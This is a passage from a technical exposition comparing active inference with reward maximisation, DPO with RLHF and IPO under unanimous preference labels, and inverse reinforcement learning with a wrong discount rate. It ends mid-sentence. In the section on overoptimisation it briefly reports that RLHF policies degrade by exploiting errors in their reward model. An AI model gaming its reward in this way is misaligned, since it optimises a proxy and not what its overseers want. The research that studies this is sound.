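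The same agent earns more at a higher temperature, because the entropy term makes up for a defect in its planning. The agent does not know which room it will reach by going left, and this adds log 2 to the entropy of its future states. It therefore goes left if 0.5 + T log 2 exceeds 0.7, which happens above T ≈ 0.29. Once in the room, it plans again, presses the correct button and earns 1.

*Sophisticated inference*, a recursive scheme that Friston and colleagues published in 2021, removes the defect. It first finds the action with the lowest expected free energy in every state at the last step. It then works back one step at a time to the present, scoring each action on the assumption that the agent will choose the same way at later steps. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the zero-temperature limit this is backward induction, the classical method for solving such problems, so the agent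 is Bellman optimal over any finite horizon. In the example, the agent goes left at every temperature. They add that the published scheme generally infers hidden states only approximately, so the reward it earns in practice depends on the accuracy of those inferences.

The theorems describe the limit as T approaches zero, not T = 0. At exactly zero, the preferences give probability zero to every state except those with the highest reward, and any plan that might visit another state has infinite expected free energy. In the example, every plan starts by entering a room that gives no reward until the agent presses a button. Every plan therefore has infinite expected free energy at T = 0, so the formula cannot rank them.

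At temperatures just above zero, however, the recursive agent loses little or no reward. Suppose it sees the state directly and has N steps and n states. The total entropy term is then between 0 and N log n, so at temperature T the agent loses at most T × N log n of expected reward. There are finitely many ways to assign an action to each state and time, so there is a smallest gap δ between the best expected reward and the next best. Below a temperature of δ/(N log n), which depends on the problem, the agent earns exactly the maximum.

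### How the limit breaks ties

If several plans earn the highest expected reward, the agent in this limit chooses those that maximise the entropy of future states minus ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping the agent's options open by committing it as little as possible to one sequence of states.

A wide spread of possible states need not give the agent any options. Suppose one door leads to a single quiet room, and another leads to a building where the agent lands in one of 100 rooms at random at every step, whatever it does. Every room gives the same reward. In the limit, an active inference agent picks the second door, although it has no control over what happens behind it. An entropy-regularised agent with a uniform reference policy chooses each door half the time, because neither door restricts its later actions. The two agents therefore earn the same reward in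 the limit but behave differently.

### An informative action against a better-paid one

Suppose a hidden switch is on or off with equal probability, and the agent can read one of two gauges. The accurate gauge shows the position of the switch and gives a reward of 0.9. The broken gauge shows "on" or "off" at random and gives a reward of 1. The accurate reading provides log 2, or about 0.693, nats of information and the broken one provides none, so their scores are 0.9 + 0.693T and 1, respectively.

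| Temperature | Accurate gauge | Broken gauge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.907 | 1 | Broken |
| 0.1 | 0.969 | 1 | Broken |
| 0.144 | 1.000 | 1 | Tie |
| 0.2 | 1.039 | 1 | Accurate |
| 1 | 1.593 | 1 | Accurate |

The choice flips at T = 0.1/log 2, about 0.144. If the rewards differ by D, it flips at T = D/log 2. The agent never gives up more than T log 2 in reward, so the value again converges uniformly as T goes to 0, but the choice does not.

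If the switch's position affects nothing later, the warm agent has given up 0.1 in reward for a useless fact. Suppose instead that the agent then bets on the position, receives a reward of 1 if it is right, and sees the result. The expected total reward is 1.9 with the accurate gauge and 1.5 with the broken one, so an agent that plans ahead and cares only about reward reads the accurate gauge. The information term makes no difference here because the result of the bet reveals the position anyway, so both routes yield log 2 of information in total.

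Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that a reward-maximising agent already seeks information if it accounts for how it will update its beliefs. Wei notes that in the recursive scheme, the reward term alone reproduces this optimal agent exactly, and adding the information gain makes the match inexact. Whether the extra term distracts the agent from its task depends on the environment.

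The agent can lose much more reward when many states are possible. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, construct a problem with two branches. One leads to a single state with a reward of 1 per step. The other leads to J states with a reward of 1 − Δ, and the agent moves among them at random whatever it does. The agent knows all the probabilities and rewards, so it has nothing to learn, yet it prefers the random branch whenever Δ is less than T log J. At T = 0.1, 150 random states are enough to make it give up half its reward. A screen of 1,000 black or white pixels flickering at random has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and if each counts as a state, an agent at T = 0.001 would give up to 0.69 of reward per step to watch it. The agent makes the right choice if T goes to zero before J goes to infinity and the wrong one if the order is reversed, so the two limits do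 not commute.

The broken gauge was also random, but it attracted no bonus because the agent's model attributed the randomness to the gauge, where it counts as ambiguity and cancels. In the flickering screen example, the model attributes the randomness to the world, so it does not cancel. An active inference agent's attraction to noise therefore depends on how its designer divides randomness between the world and the sensors.

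### Why agreement at zero does not support the extra terms

The proof of the lemma uses only the fact that entropy and ambiguity are bounded, so any other bounded quantity X could replace them. An agent that maximises reward + T × X becomes a reward maximiser as T goes to zero, whether X is information gain, minus information gain (which makes the agent avoid learning), or the number of blue objects in view, up to some maximum. All of these theories have an equally good recovery theorem.

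Evidence favours one theory over another only if it is more probable under the first. All of these theories imply reward maximisation in the limit, so showing that one of them does is no reason to prefer it. In that limit, they differ only when rewards are tied, and a small change in the rewards breaks the tie.

Control as inference, a rival to active inference, also treats choosing actions as probabilistic inference, but it keeps goals out of the model of the world by adding a variable that stands for success. According to *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020), this is why it lacks the expected information gain that active inference has. In Kandemir and Çelikok's two-branch problem, control as inference prefers the branch with the higher reward at every temperature. Active inference prefers that branch only when the temperature is low enough, and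 then the two theories agree.

Recovering reward maximisation at zero temperature is a meaningful test, because some versions of active inference fail it, including the standard scheme when it plans more than one step ahead. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of planning methods that share the same preferences and differ only in which entropy terms they add. The version with no added terms also fails, because the agent's beliefs can drift towards lucky outcomes that its actions cannot bring about. Suppose such an agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.9 and a 1% chance of 1. It weights each action by the average of exp(reward/T), so lowering the temperature makes its choice worse. It prefers the gamble below T ≈ 0.022, and at T = 0.01 it favours the gamble by about 220 to 1. A recovery theorem therefore shows that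 a framework handles chance and later choices correctly, but it gives no support to the terms that vanish at zero temperature.

Agreement is just as uninformative in problems where the extra terms are the same for every action. If each action has only one possible result, the next state has no entropy, and *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that a discounted form of sophisticated inference is identical to reward maximisation, even when the temperature is not low. Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries found that information gain is also the same for every action in linear systems with Gaussian noise. An experiment in either kind of problem could show that active inference works, but not that its information term helps. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) makes information gain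 vary again by letting the sensor noise depend on the state.

Active inference can also be recovered as a special case of a newer formulation. Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, replaces the information term with a constraint that the agent gain at least a certain amount of information. The solution matches that of expected free energy when the multiplier that enforces the constraint takes one specific value. Kouw also tracks how the multiplier changes with the amount of information required, from having no effect, through an intermediate range, to saturation, which can't be learned from the recovery result alone.

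### The case for a positive temperature

Defenders reply that behaviour at positive temperature is the point of the theory. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) presents information gain in active inference as a goal in its own right. Da Costa and colleagues ask whether reward maximisation is the right account of intelligent behaviour. They cite experiments in which people keep their options open and explore, both randomly and in a directed way, and they propose comparing the theories by how well each fits such data. This is a good reply to the charge that active inference departs from reward maximisation, but it also implies that support for the theory has to come from those data rather than from the limit.

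The data would have to distinguish active inference from a planner that explores for the sake of later reward, as in the bet on the switch, and from theories that assign the agent other preferences. At a positive temperature, an agent with full control over the odds minimises its risk by making them match its preferences exactly. If those preferences put two thirds on one outcome and one third on another, it brings about the less preferred outcome a third of the time. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions whether preferences should take the form of a desired distribution.

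In three grid worlds, Nuijten and colleagues found that their full method outperformed versions that lacked either the information terms or the correction for lucky outcomes. In some of these worlds, a sensing action was useful only because the agent could learn about its model from it, and only the full method captured that benefit. The experiments show that the information terms help in problems where information is useful, but not that they give information the right weight.

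Wei offers a partial theoretical defence. An agent that plans as if it will never update its beliefs undervalues information, and adding information gain to its reward can compensate, as the entropy term did in the coloured-rooms example. Wei proves an upper bound on the loss of such an agent. The bound is smaller with the information term than without it, but a smaller upper bound does not guarantee a smaller loss. The proof also assumes that the agent expects to gain at least 2 nats at every step, which requires at least eight possible hidden states, and that its preferences are strong enough to keep it on task.

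The strongest reason to want an information term comes from problems where the agent has to learn how its actions work, which the recovery theorems leave out. Kandemir and Çelikok study an agent that always takes the action that looks best under its current estimates. A risky action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a safe one pays slightly less than 1/2. After some bad luck with the risky action, the agent may never try it again and so never correct its estimate. They prove that this happens with probability at least 1/24. The proof covers the case where the information term has zero weight, so zero temperature does not recover optimal behaviour for a learning agent of this kind.

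A fixed positive temperature does not solve the problem either. The information gained from one more trial shrinks roughly as 1/n after n trials, while the typical error in the estimated value shrinks only as 1/√n. After 10,000 trials, these are about 0.0001 and 0.01. The information term therefore fades long before the agent has good reason to stop exploring, so the agent can still permanently abandon the best action. If it instead chooses actions at random with probabilities that depend on their scores, it keeps exploring, but the rate at which it makes mistakes never falls to zero. In both cases, its total expected loss grows in proportion to the number of trials.

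Kandemir and Çelikok repair the theory by using the square root of the information gain, scaled by the range of possible future values and a slowly growing factor. If the agent's description of the world omits nothing relevant, the total loss grows only as the square root of the number of steps. For a fixed reward, their guarantee is no better than that of methods that count how often the agent has tried each action. Their method has an advantage over methods tuned to one reward when someone chooses new goals in response to the agent's data.

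In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) prove that an active inference agent learns the truth and keeps its total loss bounded if its curiosity, the weight on information gain, is high enough. This need not conflict with Kandemir and Çelikok's negative results, because Li and colleagues study problems that combine learning with optimisation and treat the weight as tunable, whereas the negative results hold it fixed. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) changes the weight during learning, raising it when useful information is scarce relative to the reward at stake and lowering it as the agent's beliefs settle.

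## Fine-tuning on human preferences when the comparisons become one-sided

The agents discussed so far had a reward to maximise, but nobody can write down a reward for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers of language models therefore show annotators two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and fine-tune the model on these preferences. Two popular methods for this fine-tuning have exactly the same optimum, provided that no preference in the data is unanimous. Real datasets often contain unanimous preferences because they hold only one or a few judgements of each pair.

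### From comparisons to a policy

The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each answer a score r. The probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is then

p = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

This is the choice rule of the two-action agent at temperature 1, with scores in place of values. Solving for the difference in scores gives logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A difference of 1 corresponds to p = 0.73, and a difference of 4.6 to p = 0.99.

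Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. Developers first train a separate reward model to give answers the scores that make the recorded comparisons most probable. They then train the language model by entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. The reference is the language model as it was before this second stage, and the temperature is β, the weight of the penalty for departing from that reference. At the optimum, the probability of an answer with score r is therefore proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β).

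Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, ran this formula backwards. The reward of an answer equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the optimal model divided by its probability under the reference, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels when two answers are compared. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. The method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), works with the change in log-odds between the two answers,

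h = log(model(A)/model(B)) − log(reference(A)/reference(B)),

and minimises the average of −log σ(βh) over the comparisons that A won, with the roles swapped where B won.

Suppose annotators compare A and B very many times and prefer A in a fraction p of cases. The average loss on the pair is −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh). Its derivative with respect to βh is σ(βh) − p, which vanishes when σ(βh) = p, so at the optimum

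h = logit(p)/β.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) gives the same optimum for a single pair. RLHF also has this optimum, because its reward model learns a score difference of logit(p) and its second stage divides that difference by β.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) proved in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that RLHF and DPO share an optimum even when people's preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which case both methods make the same error. The proof relies on two assumptions that fail in practice, that some set of finite scores fits the data best and that the policy can be any distribution over answers.

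### Two orders for β and p

For any fixed p below 1, raising the weight β brings the fine-tuned model back to the reference, as it should. The table gives exp(h), the factor by which fine-tuning multiplies the odds of A against B.

| Share preferring A | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.9 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 9 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 99 | 1.58 |
| 0.9999 | 10⁴⁰ | 9,999 | 2.51 |
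| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

If β goes to infinity while p stays fixed below 1, the factor goes to 1, and it stays there when p then goes to 1. If p goes to 1 first, the factor is infinite for every β, so increasing β afterwards does not reduce it. If the two limits are taken together, with the share of dissenting judgements shrinking as exp(−cβ), the factor tends to exp(c), which can be any number above 1. Azar and colleagues concluded that the penalty grows weaker as preferences become more deterministic, until at p = 1 the optimal policy never gives the losing answer, whatever the penalty's weight.

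The middle of the table is less alarming than the bottom row. With β = 10, a factor of 99 requires all but about one judgement in 10²⁰ to agree. No real population of annotators agrees that closely, so a true preference, however strong, will hardly overcome a heavy penalty. The large numbers in the left-hand column apply to whole answers, and a factor of 9 × 10¹⁹ spread over 200 tokens (pieces of words) is about 1.26 per token. If developers knew each p exactly, p = 1 would be a degenerate point that they could mostly ignore.

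### How a few judgements turn into certainty

The value of p has to be estimated from data, however, and the estimate can be exactly 1 even when the true value is lower. Azar and colleagues give the example of a true p of 0.8. One judgement always gives an estimate of 0 or 1. Three judgements are unanimous 52% of the time, ten are unanimous 11% of the time, and thirty about 0.1% of the time. The correct factor for this pair is 4 at β = 1 and 1.15 at β = 10. A unanimous result instead makes the factor infinite, or zero if the annotators agreed on the worse answer.

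Collecting more judgements solves the problem for any given pair, but no fixed number is enough for every pair. With n judgements and p = 1 − 1/n, the annotators are unanimous about 37% of the time, even when n is large. The order of limits also matters. If the number of judgements goes to infinity first, the factor converges to its correct value, and increasing the penalty β then moves it towards 1. If β grows first, with only three judgements per pair, the factor stays at infinity or zero for about half of all pairs like this one.

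In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) assume that each answer in the dataset appears in only one pair and that the policy can set each answer's probability separately. For any positive β, DPO's loss then approaches its minimum only as the odds of every winner against its loser go to infinity. They argue that these assumptions are more realistic than they look, since a typical dataset has one or a few judgements per pair and the policy has billions of parameters.

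The winners need not become more likely. The loss depends only on the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, so the model can reach the minimum by giving the losers zero probability and the winners a small positive one. Suppose a model gives the winner a probability of one in a million, the loser 10⁻³⁰, and an answer outside the dataset nearly all the rest. With equal reference probabilities and β = 1, the loss on this pair is about 10⁻²⁴, although the model almost never gives the answer that people preferred. Fisch and colleagues prove that DPO's minimisers include policies of this kind.

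In principle RLHF has the same flaw, because a reward model can fit unanimous data perfectly only if the difference in scores is infinite. Azar and colleagues suggest that the flaw matters less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the scores finite. For example, suppose the reward model's loss on a unanimous pair includes a penalty of 0.005d², where d is the difference in scores. The loss is then lowest when d is about 3.4. The policy stage divides d by β, so the odds of the preferred response rise by a factor of 29 over the reference policy at β = 1, but only 1.4 at β = 10. β therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference again. DPO has no separate reward model, and so no obvious place to add this regularisation.

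Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, that the two methods are equivalent only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred answer the higher probability, which can fail when the reference strongly favours the other answer. If the reference favours the other answer by 1,000 to 1, then with p = 0.99 and β = 1 the optimal model still favours it by about 10 to 1. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make the better answer the more likely one. But this also happens under RLHF, and the derivation of h = logit(p)/β doesn't depend on which answer the reference favours. Yang, Zhang and colleagues find a difference between the methods because they treat DPO as raising the preferred answer's odds without limit, which it does only when the labels are one-sided. The guarantee for their own method also assumes that preferences are not degenerate.

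### A bounded alternative

Azar and colleagues traced the infinity to the logit, which has no upper limit. They define a family of objectives that maximise the average of some increasing function of p, minus the KL penalty. Choosing the logit gives back RLHF and DPO when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Choosing p itself gives *identity preference optimisation* (IPO), whose optimum satisfies

h = (P(A) − P(B))/β,

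where P(A) is the probability that people prefer A to an answer drawn at random from the source of the comparisons. In training, IPO minimises the average of

(h − 1/(2β))²

over the recorded comparisons, with h measured from winner to loser. A pair that always comes out the same way therefore has a finite target.

Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so h never exceeds 1/β, whatever people prefer. As β grows, the policy's log-odds converge to the reference's uniformly over all preferences, so the limits in β and p can be taken in either order. When there are only two answers and they are equally common in the data, h is (p − ½)/β. A unanimous preference then multiplies the preferred answer's odds by 1.65 at β = 1 and by 1.05 at β = 10.

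Azar and colleagues checked the difference on a toy problem with three answers, ranked by one judgement of each pair. They trained each policy for 18,000 steps and repeated every run with 10 random seeds. DPO always converged to a policy that gave only the top answer, at every penalty weight they tried, while IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when the penalty was heavy. In another test, DPO drove the probability of an answer that had never won to zero. They consider this second case more common in real data, since a small dataset samples many answers only once.

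IPO gains this continuity by giving up exact recovery. Even with unlimited data and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, it multiplies the odds by 1.63 at p = 0.99 and β = 1, where RLHF multiplies them by 99. It also barely separates a strong preference from an overwhelming one, which is a drawback if the losing answer is dangerous and the near-unanimity is genuine. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that with one judgement per pair, IPO sets the same target for every pair, so it pushes too hard on pairs that are nearly tied and too gently on clear ones. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts the fixed target as an advantage when labels are noisy, because it bounds the influence of a mislabelled pair.

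The closed form in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that the IPO optimum also depends on which answers the annotators saw. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 99% of the time and B to C 98.5% of the time, which fits the Bradley–Terry model. If nearly all the sampled answers are B, A's average win rate against them is about 0.1 higher than B's, and at β = 0.1 IPO multiplies A's odds against B by 2.7. If nearly all of them are C, the difference is about 0.005 and the factor is 1.05. With enough data on the pairs, DPO's factor is 58 in both cases.

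IPO does not always keep the model near the reference either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not the probability of either one. Azar and colleagues give an example in their own appendix, in which the data compare only the first two of three answers. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, including one that almost always gives the third. Their proof that the optimum is unique requires the comparisons to cover every answer the reference can produce, and no dataset comes close to that for a language model.

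### When the model cannot represent the optimum

So far the policy could be any distribution over answers. A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing the probability of one answer changes others too. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that, given unlimited data from the Bradley–Terry model, DPO then picks the policy whose implied preferences are closest to the true ones in KL divergence. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data. These weights make no difference if the model can represent a policy that fits the true preferences exactly, but otherwise they can determine which policy DPO picks.

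Their example has three answers with rewards 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference and a policy with a single parameter θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1, so raising the probability of the first answer lowers that of the second, which is the best. When nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO fits that pair, which gives θ = 1/β and makes the best answer less likely. At β = 10, the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.968. The RLHF optimum within the same policy class has θ ≈ −1/(2β) and raises the expected reward to 2.017.

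If the three pairs are equally common, DPO gives θ ≈ −0.43/β, close to the RLHF answer. DPO moves θ the wrong way once the pair without the best answer is more than about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. The most lopsided preference in the example is only 88 to 12, so this failure is separate from the one at p = 1.

Increasing the penalty β does not correct this error. For large β, DPO changes the expected reward by about −1/(3β) and RLHF by about +1/(6β). Both changes vanish as β grows, and both policies converge to the reference policy. However, DPO's error does not shrink relative to RLHF's improvement, because DPO still loses about twice as much reward as RLHF gains.

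When the policy class is slightly too small, whether the equivalence degrades gradually depends on the data. Suppose some policy in the class implies rewards within e of the true ones for every answer. Its average divergence from the true preferences is then at most e²/2, and so is that of the policy DPO chooses. For a pair that makes up a share w of the comparisons, Pinsker's inequality then puts DPO's implied preference within e/(2√w) of the true one. With e = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 for a pair with a quarter of the data and 0.5, which is almost no guarantee, for a pair with a hundredth. DPO is therefore continuous at the recovery point for any fixed mix of comparisons, but this bound is not uniform over mixes.

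Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to each answer's implied reward and restricts these numbers to directions that leave the RLHF optimum unchanged, at least when β is large. The numbers can then absorb whatever part of the true reward the policy cannot express. They tested it on three models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. For the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, they measured the share of correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects:

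| Method | Trained on general preference data | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The gain is largest where the training data differ from the test data, which is consistent with an explanation based on the mix of comparisons. But the added numbers could also help by absorbing the unlimited margins needed to fit one-sided labels. The comparison with DPO does not separate the two effects, and the failures described by the first two models can easily occur together.

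Greater capacity also cannot help when no set of scores fits people's preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this mismatch in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* by adding up the log-odds around triangles of answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. The ranking is consistent, but the sum is log 9, or about 2.2. For it to be zero, people would have to prefer A to C about 99% of the time.

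With comparisons drawn evenly from these three answers, the best possible scores give probabilities of 84%, 84% and 96%. The model still raises the odds of the preferred answer in every pair, but by the wrong amounts. The loss stays about 0.016 nats above its minimum however large the model or the dataset, within the upper bound of 0.045 nats implied by a theorem by Wills and colleagues. They also prove that a mismatch of this kind always leaves some excess loss if all the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They assume that no preference is deterministic and leave the case of p = 1 to future work.

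### Does practice supply the missing restraint?

A natural reply is that nobody trains DPO to its minimum. Azar and colleagues themselves mention early stopping as a partial remedy, and it is easy to see why β would still matter to a run that stops early. According to the formulas in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), the gradient on a one-sided pair has size β × σ(−βh), which fades as h grows. If training halts once the gradient falls below a tolerance t, then

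h = log(β/t − 1)/β.

With t = 0.001, the odds change by a factor of about 1,000 at β = 1 and 2.5 at β = 10. Stopping training has the same effect as replacing p = 1 with p = 1 − t/β. The change in the odds becomes infinite again if t goes to zero before β goes to infinity. This is what Fisch and colleagues mean when they write that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but not prevent it.

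Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this most directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third method at seven values of β. After one pass through the data, divergence from the reference model clearly depended on β for all three methods. The penalty therefore does restrain DPO over a normal training run, which the p = 1 limit describes poorly.

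Even with this restraint, summaries first improved and then got worse as models moved further from the reference. With a light penalty, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data and then declined. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes such humped curves as common in methods of this type. IPO ended closer to the reference than DPO at the same β, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline, as one would expect if the unlimited margin were part of the cause. The margin can't be the whole cause, because RLHF shows a similar decline when a policy exploits errors in its reward model.

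Early stopping works only if the developer knows when to stop. For DPO, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found little or no relation between the quality of a model's summaries and either its training loss or its accuracy at predicting preferences. The statistics that training produces automatically are therefore a poor guide to when to stop, so the developer has to evaluate the model's answers during training.

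Limited capacity is the weakest defence. Under the same penalty, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference than the larger ones and began to deteriorate almost at once. The smaller models also relied more on simple features such as answer length. A small model may be unable to fit every comparison separately, but it can fit many of them with one crude rule, and that rule also changes answers that nobody compared. One would expect this kind of side effect from Gopalan and colleagues' three-answer example.

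Later experiments also found that the penalty matters and can be set too low. *GAW-PO* (2026) averaged scores on 11 benchmarks over three runs and found that DPO did best with β near 0.02, below the commonly used value of about 0.1, but deteriorated sharply at smaller values. A version that weights the tokens of an answer differently kept improving as β fell, and at 0.002 it beat the best DPO result, so a small β does not by itself ruin a model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found a smaller effect in the usual range of β. After one pass through 3,000 comparisons, a 7-billion-parameter model gave confident but false answers to 7.32% of 22,267 questions at β = 0.1 and to 7.64% at β = 0.05.

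Smoothing the labels is a more principled fix because it changes the optimum as well as the speed of training. In the version that *DARC* (2026) calls conservative DPO, the loss treats each recorded winner as the true one with probability 1 − ε, where 0 < ε < ½. A unanimous pair then has its optimum at h = logit(1 − ε)/β. With ε = 0.1, the odds change by a factor of at most 9 at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 10, so for a fixed ε a heavy enough penalty again keeps every pair near the reference. At β = 0.1 the cap is 3.5 billion, which is too high to constrain the odds much. Smoothing also distorts preferences that are well measured. With ε = 0.1, a true p of 0.99 becomes 0.892, which lowers the odds from 99:1 to about 8:1.

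A cap on the scores has a similar effect. Wills and colleagues limit each score to between −B and B, which keeps the change in odds below exp(2B/β) even for unanimous pairs. Their error bound for finite data contains a term that grows roughly in proportion to B and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. With B = 5 and 95% confidence, that term alone falls below 0.1 nats only after about 74,000 comparisons. Doubling B lets strong preferences count for more, but it quadruples the number of comparisons needed.

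Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model instead. They train one on the comparisons and then fit the language model's implied rewards to its finite scores, which restores the limit on those rewards that DPO removed. A more cautious version allows for errors in the scores by guarding against the worst case across several reward models. These methods performed about as well as DPO and IPO when the preference data were unbiased, and better than both when the data were biased.

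## Inferring a reward from behaviour with a slightly wrong discount rate

People's actions, like annotators' judgements, are evidence about what people want. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner observes someone following a policy and looks for a reward that would explain it. Any reward that reproduces the behaviour is enough for a developer who only wants to imitate the person, but a developer who wants to know what the person is trying to achieve needs the correct reward.

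The learner has to assume a *behavioural model*, a rule that gives the policy a person would follow for each possible reward. Under the *optimality* model, the person always takes a best action. A *Boltzmann-rational* person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/T), where T is the temperature and Q is the expected total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards. Under the *maximum causal entropy* model, the person follows the optimal policy of entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with a uniform reference policy, which also accounts for the person's randomness at later steps.

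Each model also contains a discount rate and a description of how actions lead to new states. The recovery point is a model that is right in all these respects. This point is hard to reach because studies of how people discount future rewards give a wide range of estimates.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even a correct model does not determine the reward completely. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

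γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount rate. This change is called *potential shaping*. Along any path, each Φ(s′) cancels against the −Φ(s) of the next step once discounting is taken into account, and only −Φ(starting state) survives. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

Two other changes also preserve the ranking. One is multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. The other, called S′-redistribution, changes how an action's reward depends on its result while keeping the action's expected reward the same. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other.

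Shaping or redistributing the reward does not change a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy policy, but every other change to the reward does. Skalse and Abate (2024) combine these facts into an exact recovery result in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. If the person fits one of these two models and the learner assumes that model, then with unlimited data the learner finds a reward that ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

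### A distance between rewards

We need a distance between rewards to describe what happens near the recovery point. The ordinary numerical difference is a poor choice. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. The difference between 0.001 times a reward and −0.001 times it is small, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose a distance that avoids both problems. To compare two rewards, they replace each with the smallest reward, measured by Euclidean length, that shaping and redistribution can produce from it, and divide that reward by its length. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two results (other versions agree up to constant factors). It is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

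A reward that makes all policies equally good shrinks to zero in the first step, so its distance from every other reward is exactly 0.5. A learner could therefore guarantee a distance of at most 0.5 without looking at any data, by always answering that the person is indifferent. (Skalse and Abate describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly unrelated rewards, but under their definition two rewards at right angles are about 0.71 apart.)

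The STARC distance also bounds the true reward that can be lost by relying on the learned reward to choose between policies. Suppose someone switches to a policy that the learned reward ranks at least as high as their current one. Skalse and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the STARC distance, and that the worst such loss is at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties is equivalent to STARC up to constant factors, so a more lenient distance would come with a weaker guarantee.

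### When the discount rate is slightly wrong

In 2023, Skalse and Abate showed that a wrong discount rate breaks exact recovery, but presumed that a nearly correct rate would still give a similar ranking. Their 2024 paper shows that it might not. If the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, a STARC distance below 0.5 cannot be guaranteed, whichever discount rate one uses to compare the rewards. This result holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the three above, and for every environment in which actions affect the next state.

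For example, suppose someone can either decline an offer or pay now and receive a return one step later. Declining has a reward of 0, paying has a reward of −98.5 and the return has a reward of 100. The person's discount rate is 0.99, so accepting is worth −98.5 + 99 = 0.5, and at a temperature of 1 a Boltzmann-rational person accepts 62% of the time. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.98 infers only that the reward for paying plus 0.98 times the reward for the return equals 0.5. Many pairs of rewards satisfy this condition, including three of the four in the table.

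| Reward function | Paying | Return | Worth of offer at 0.98 | Worth of offer at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | −98.5 | 100 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned, version A | −97.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Learned, version B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned, version C | 98.5 | −100 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

At a rate of 0.98, all three learned versions rank accepting above declining and the true reward ranks declining above accepting, so the STARC distance is 1. At 0.99, versions A and B give the right ranking and C gives the wrong one, but the learner cannot tell from the data which version to choose.

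The same thing happens in larger environments. Write γ₂ for the person's discount rate and γ₁ for the learner's. Adding K(γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) to the true reward does not affect the person's behaviour, however large K is. But

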